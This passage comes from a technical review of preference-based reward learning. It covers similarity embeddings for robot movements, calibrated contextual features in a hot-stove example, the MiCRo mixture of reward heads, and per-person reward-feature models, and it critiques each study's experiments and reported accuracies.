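where α is the gap that training tries to leave between similar and dissimilar movements. With α = 1 and distances of 1 for A–B, 3 for A–C and 1.5 for B–C, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.5. Training therefore moves B towards A and away from C. Afterwards the embedding stays frozen, and a small network on top of it learns each reward from preference pairs.

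Bobu and colleagues tested this in a small grid world and on a simulated robot arm, where 2,037 numbers describe each movement. A simulated person judged both similarity and preference by four features, such as the distance from a laptop and whether the robot held its cup upright. With 1,000 similarity answers, the method predicted 20 new preferences better than embeddings trained on other preferences or on reconstructing the movements. With 100 answers, it did no better on the arm than an untrained network.

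Surprisingly, the untrained network often beat embeddings trained on preferences. Those embeddings may have learned features that only happened to accompany the preferred movements.

The paper plots the saving in preference comparisons as curves but gives no overall figure. Collecting similarity answers also takes effort, so an embedding that needs 1,000 of them makes sense only if it serves many rewards or many people. In a study with 10 people, who gave 100 similarity answers each, the shared embedding predicted the relevant features about twice as well as an untrained network. It also improved predictions of people's preferences, even for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out, but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation.

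### Similarity answers and new tasks

Participants judged similarity without a stated task, and the method assumes that their answers will be useful for any task. A reward can give a new weight, even a negative one, to any feature the embedding represents, but the participants' answers already weight some features more than others. Someone who cares mostly about height will usually pair two movements at the same height, even if only one passes over the laptop, and training then moves those two closer together in the embedding.

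Suppose this shrinks a difference in laptop distance from 1 to 0.1. A training step on a preference pair that differs only in laptop distance changes the pair's margin in proportion to the squared length of the difference vector, so the change is now a hundredth as large. A task that depends on the laptop will be harder to learn. Muttenthaler and colleagues found the same problem with images, where judgements about broad categories damaged finer distinctions.

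The simulations couldn't reveal this problem, because the simulated person judged similarity using the same four features that determined the test preferences. In the human study, the researchers told participants in advance which two features mattered. Some still reported trouble trading one feature off against the other, so their similarity answers may already have reflected preferences. A better test would collect similarity answers under one task and measure how well they help a model learn a reward for another.

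The embedding also stays the same in every context, whereas Born and colleagues used a context image to adjust similarities. The robot can learn one reward for the favourite mug and another for the steaming meal, but something else has to select which one it uses.

### The hot stove

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters: Learning Generalizable Rewards via Calibrated Features*, try to avoid learning a separate reward for each context. In their example, a robot working near a stove can pass over it freely when it is off, but should stay farther away the hotter it gets. They argue that the user values safety equally in both cases and that heat changes only how much distance matters to safety.

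Their reward has one term for each feature. If φᵢ(s) is the ordinary value of feature i in state s, such as distance from the stove, a small neural network gᵢ converts it into a *calibrated feature*:

φ′ᵢ(s) = gᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + θ₂φ′₂(s) + … + θₘφ′ₘ(s)

The network gᵢ receives the whole state, including the stove's temperature, and has to learn which parts affect feature i. The weights θ stay the same in every context. This design builds in the kind of interaction that an ordinary reward model needs in its hidden states for its fixed scalar head to respond to context.

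For example, the researchers gave their simulated users a rule in which distance and heat both range from 0 to 1. When the stove is off, the calibrated value is always 1. When it is on, the value is (distance + 1)² + 2(heat − 1)² − 3, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

| Heat | Distance 0.5 | Distance 0.8 | Distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |

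If the weight on this feature is 1, moving from 0.8 to 1 adds 0 to the reward when the stove is off, 0.26 at medium heat and 0.76 at full heat.

Preference pairs alone can't separate the weights from the calibration, because doubling φ′ᵢ and halving θᵢ leaves every reward unchanged, as with the rescaled film and user vectors. The researchers therefore ask people about one feature at a time. In a *contextual feature query*, a person sees two states and says in which one the robot better respects a feature, such as distance from the stove, given the context. People can also answer that the states are equal, as they might for any two positions above a cold stove. Training fits each calibrated feature to these answers with a Bradley–Terry model and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Ordinary preference pairs then determine θ.

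### Simulated users and twelve real ones

A simulated robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The context was the stove's heat and one property of the object: the block's weight, the cup's fullness or the utensil's sharpness. The method received 100 contextual queries for each feature that depended on context. A multi-task method, included for comparison, learned a shared embedding from the same number of ordinary preference queries, often answered by several simulated users. Both methods then learned new rewards from a few more preference pairs. The table averages the published accuracies over the three settings.

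| Features affected by context | Extra preference pairs | Calibrated features | Best multi-task version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 80.1% | 68.3% |
| One | 10 | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| All three | 5 | 80.3% | 73.7% |
| All three | 10 | 83.2% | 75.8% |

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report improvements of up to 15 percentage points and say the method matches the alternatives with a tenth as many preference pairs. But the simulation favours the method in two ways. The true rewards had exactly the form that the method assumes, with the same weights in every context. And when only one feature depended on context, the researchers specified which one for this method, whereas the multi-task method had to learn it.

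The learned features also failed to capture the motivating case, in which distance stops mattering when the stove is off. The paper attributes this to random sampling. The simulated rule may explain why, since its exception for a cold stove applies only when heat is exactly zero. Heat was drawn from a continuous range, so the training data would almost never contain an example of the exception.

Twelve people then taught the method their preferences about how far a robot should stay from a hot stove and from a person when holding a sharp utensil. Each answered 100 queries per feature, which took about 10 minutes. They inspected unlabelled versions trained on different numbers of their answers and rated how well each matched what they wanted, on a scale from 4 to 28.

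| Answers used | Average rating | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary feature) | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 1.8 |

People can evidently answer these questions, and about 50 answers seem to be enough for one simple relationship. But the study compared calibrated features only with a feature that ignored the context. It didn't learn complete rewards or compare the method with a multi-task model, so the claim that the method needs fewer preference pairs is supported only by simulation.

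Participants also disagreed about how the context should matter. Seven described much the same preference for the stove, while the other five each wanted something different. One wanted the robot to stay further from a hotter stove except when the robot was holding a spatula. That preference depends on two parts of the context at once, which the method allows but the experiment didn't test.

### When the preference itself changes

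If the user is in a hurry and now cares more about speed than about keeping the robot cool, a contextual feature query won't reveal the change. Being in a hurry doesn't affect how well the robot keeps its distance from the stove, so people should give the same answers as before. The change belongs in θ, which the model keeps fixed, so the user has to supply new preference pairs. Five or ten might be enough with the calibrated features frozen, but none of the simulations included a context that changed θ.

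The reward function could still represent a person caring less about safety when in a hurry. If hurry is part of the state, multiplying the calibrated safety feature by 0.2 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 0.2. Preferences and importance are therefore separate only because the researchers ask about them separately. The distinction matters when the model is used for a new person. A cold stove makes distance from it less important for almost everyone, so that adjustment should carry over, but being in a hurry might make some people accept more risk and not others.

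A calibrated feature can represent some reversals. For example, the value for height could be greatest near the table when the robot holds the favourite mug, and greatest far above it when there is steam. This works only if people take "respecting" height to mean opposite things in the two contexts and the robot can tell which mug it is holding.

### Mixing several rewards

For chatbots, nobody has a complete list of features to calibrate. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, instead train several scalar heads on the same frozen hidden states. A small network called a router reads the prompt x and gives each head a share fₖ(x), with the shares adding up to 1. The probability that reply y₁ beats reply y₂ is

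P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = Σ fₖ(x) σ(rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂))

where rₖ is the reward from head k. The first stage trains the heads and the router on ordinary preference pairs, with a penalty that discourages the router from relying on one head.

The second stage trains only the router, on 50 preference pairs for each quality of interest, with the context written into the prompt. For each pair, the target share for a head is proportional to

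(current share) × pₖ^(1/τ)

where pₖ is the probability that head k gives to the correct choice. Suppose two heads have equal shares and give the correct choice probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With τ = 1, their new shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The experiments used τ = 0.001 or less, which gives nearly all the weight to whichever head did best on that pair. The router's output can still be a mixture, because different heads win on different pairs.

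Shen and colleagues motivate this with a proof that a single Bradley–Terry reward has an irreducible error when the labels come from groups with different preferences. Suppose two equal groups choose the first reply with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The best single reward predicts 0.5, and its loss is 0.37 higher than that of a predictor given the group. But an equal mixture of two heads, each perfect for one group, also predicts 0.5, and the proof applies to any predictor that isn't given the labeler's group. Extra heads therefore remove this error only if the prompt or stated context helps identify the group.

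The experiments used the Reasonable Preference Reversal data and HelpSteer2, in which people rated replies on five qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. The researchers converted the ratings for each quality into separate preference pairs and mixed the pairs together, so the same two replies could appear with opposite labels. They also trained on preference-700K, a large mixture of public datasets.

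| Training data | Test data | Single reward | MiCRo | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 78.3% | 2.0 |
| Reversals | Reversals | 65.9% | 82.2% | 16.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | Reversals | 77.5% | 81.3% | 3.8 |
| preference-700K | Reversals | 80.0% | 81.1% | 1.0 |

The 16-point gain is mostly due to a poor comparison model, the single-reward model. MiCRo's accuracy on the reversals hardly depends on its training data, but the single-reward model does 12 to 14 points worse when it trains on the reversals, because those pairs contradict one another without the criteria. It was right on only 33% of comparisons about scientific rigour, so training on the other qualities had led it to tend to score the less rigorous reply higher.

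The single reward's scores are also identical in the experiments with and without context, which suggests that it never received the criterion. A fairer comparison would use one scalar head trained on prompts that contain the criterion. Pitis and colleagues trained a model this way, and it reached 98.5% on their version of the test. Shen and colleagues regrouped the data, so their scores aren't directly comparable with that result.

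The individual heads learned different preferences. One was right on every comparison about clarity but only 33% of those about creativity, while another was right on 28% of the clarity comparisons and 90% of the creativity ones. On creativity, MiCRo scored 63%, below the single reward's 68%, although its best head scored 90%. Tripling the number of examples for the router, which chooses between the heads, raised MiCRo's score only to 67%. The router therefore seems to limit performance on creativity more than the heads do.

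### Fitting the weights to each person

Preferences can also conflict because people differ. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, handle this with a *reward-feature model*:

r(x, y; person h) = w_h · φ(x, y)

The model learns the features φ from many people's comparisons, along with a weight vector w_h for each person, which is effectively that person's own scalar head. For a new user, it keeps φ frozen and fits only w_h, which is ordinary logistic regression. The training data must record which comparisons came from the same person, but it need not identify that person.

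That record affects which features the model learns. If half the raters like long replies and half dislike them, a single reward model does best by ignoring length, so training does not push its embedding to represent it. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments, refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each new user barely improved it. Training with a separate w_h for each rater preserved the features people disagreed on.

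One experiment used simulated users who each either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features, such as a reply's length or its share of adverbs, which allows 8,192 kinds of user. The model had to learn its own features from comparisons made by 60 of these users. The table shows its accuracy for 500 new users.

| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
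| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Each answer can rule out at most half of the remaining kinds of user on average, so five answers still leave about 256 possibilities. With 10 comparisons, a reward-feature model did much better than a single reward or networks with more adjustable parameters per user. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the same 10 comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance. Both models date from 2024, and few people choose replies by their share of vowels, another of the 13 features. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well newer models infer realistic preferences.

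A second experiment used 8 or 10 existing reward models as raters in place of people. After the researchers removed pairs on which the raters mostly agreed, the reward-feature model matched or beat a single reward in most cases. Neither experiment involved real individuals, although the reward models used as raters had learned from human data.

The weights also stay fixed for each person. Suppose a user prefers warm replies when upset and blunt ones at work. If the prompts make the situation clear, φ can represent the difference. If they don't, the two sets of comparisons cancel out, and the user seems not to care about warmth.

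### The cost of more flexible weights

Giving each context its own weights means learning more weights from the same comparisons. A reward with 32 features needs 32 weights, but separate weights for 10 contexts make 320, and 1,000 preference pairs then provide only 100 per context. If the better reply to one kind of prompt is always both warmer and longer, pairs from other kinds of prompt can no longer help separate the effects of the two features. Sharing features or heads across contexts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In MiCRo, too few heads failed to capture the different preferences, while more heads required more labelled examples to train the router.

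Barreto and colleagues' analysis also shows when the extra flexibility is wasted. If everyone has the same preferences, letting the weights vary can't lower the best achievable error, and it will usually increase the amount of data needed. If people do disagree, the number of people matters more than the number of comparisons from each. With m people and n comparisons per person, the main term in their bound on the gap between training error and true error is proportional to

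√((V₁/n + V₂)/m)

where V₁ measures how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons and V₂ how much the average loss varies between people. More comparisons per person reduce only the first part. If V₁ and V₂ are equal, collecting 100 comparisons from each of 10 people makes this term about seven times as large as collecting one from each of 1,000. In practice a reward-feature model needs more than one comparison per person, because a single answer can't determine someone's weights.

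MiCRo relies on a stated context that names the quality that should decide the comparison. Real users seldom name it, and MiCRo lists implicit context as future work. Guessing the context wrongly can also be worse than ignoring it. If the router sent a request for clarity to the head that is best at creativity, accuracy would be 28%, compared with 47% for the single reward. Some heads may also have learned harmful preferences, since nobody chooses what each head represents. Shen and colleagues suggest testing every head on safety data and switching off any that favour the rejected replies.

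Contexts missing from the training data are harder to guard against. The robot that never saw a cold stove learned a rule that was plausible at every temperature except cold, and the gap barely affected its average accuracy. MiCRo transferred from HelpSteer2 to the reversal data, but the criteria in both describe familiar qualities of a reply. A stricter test would hold out whole kinds of context, including some that reverse a preference, and measure how often the model reverses it too.
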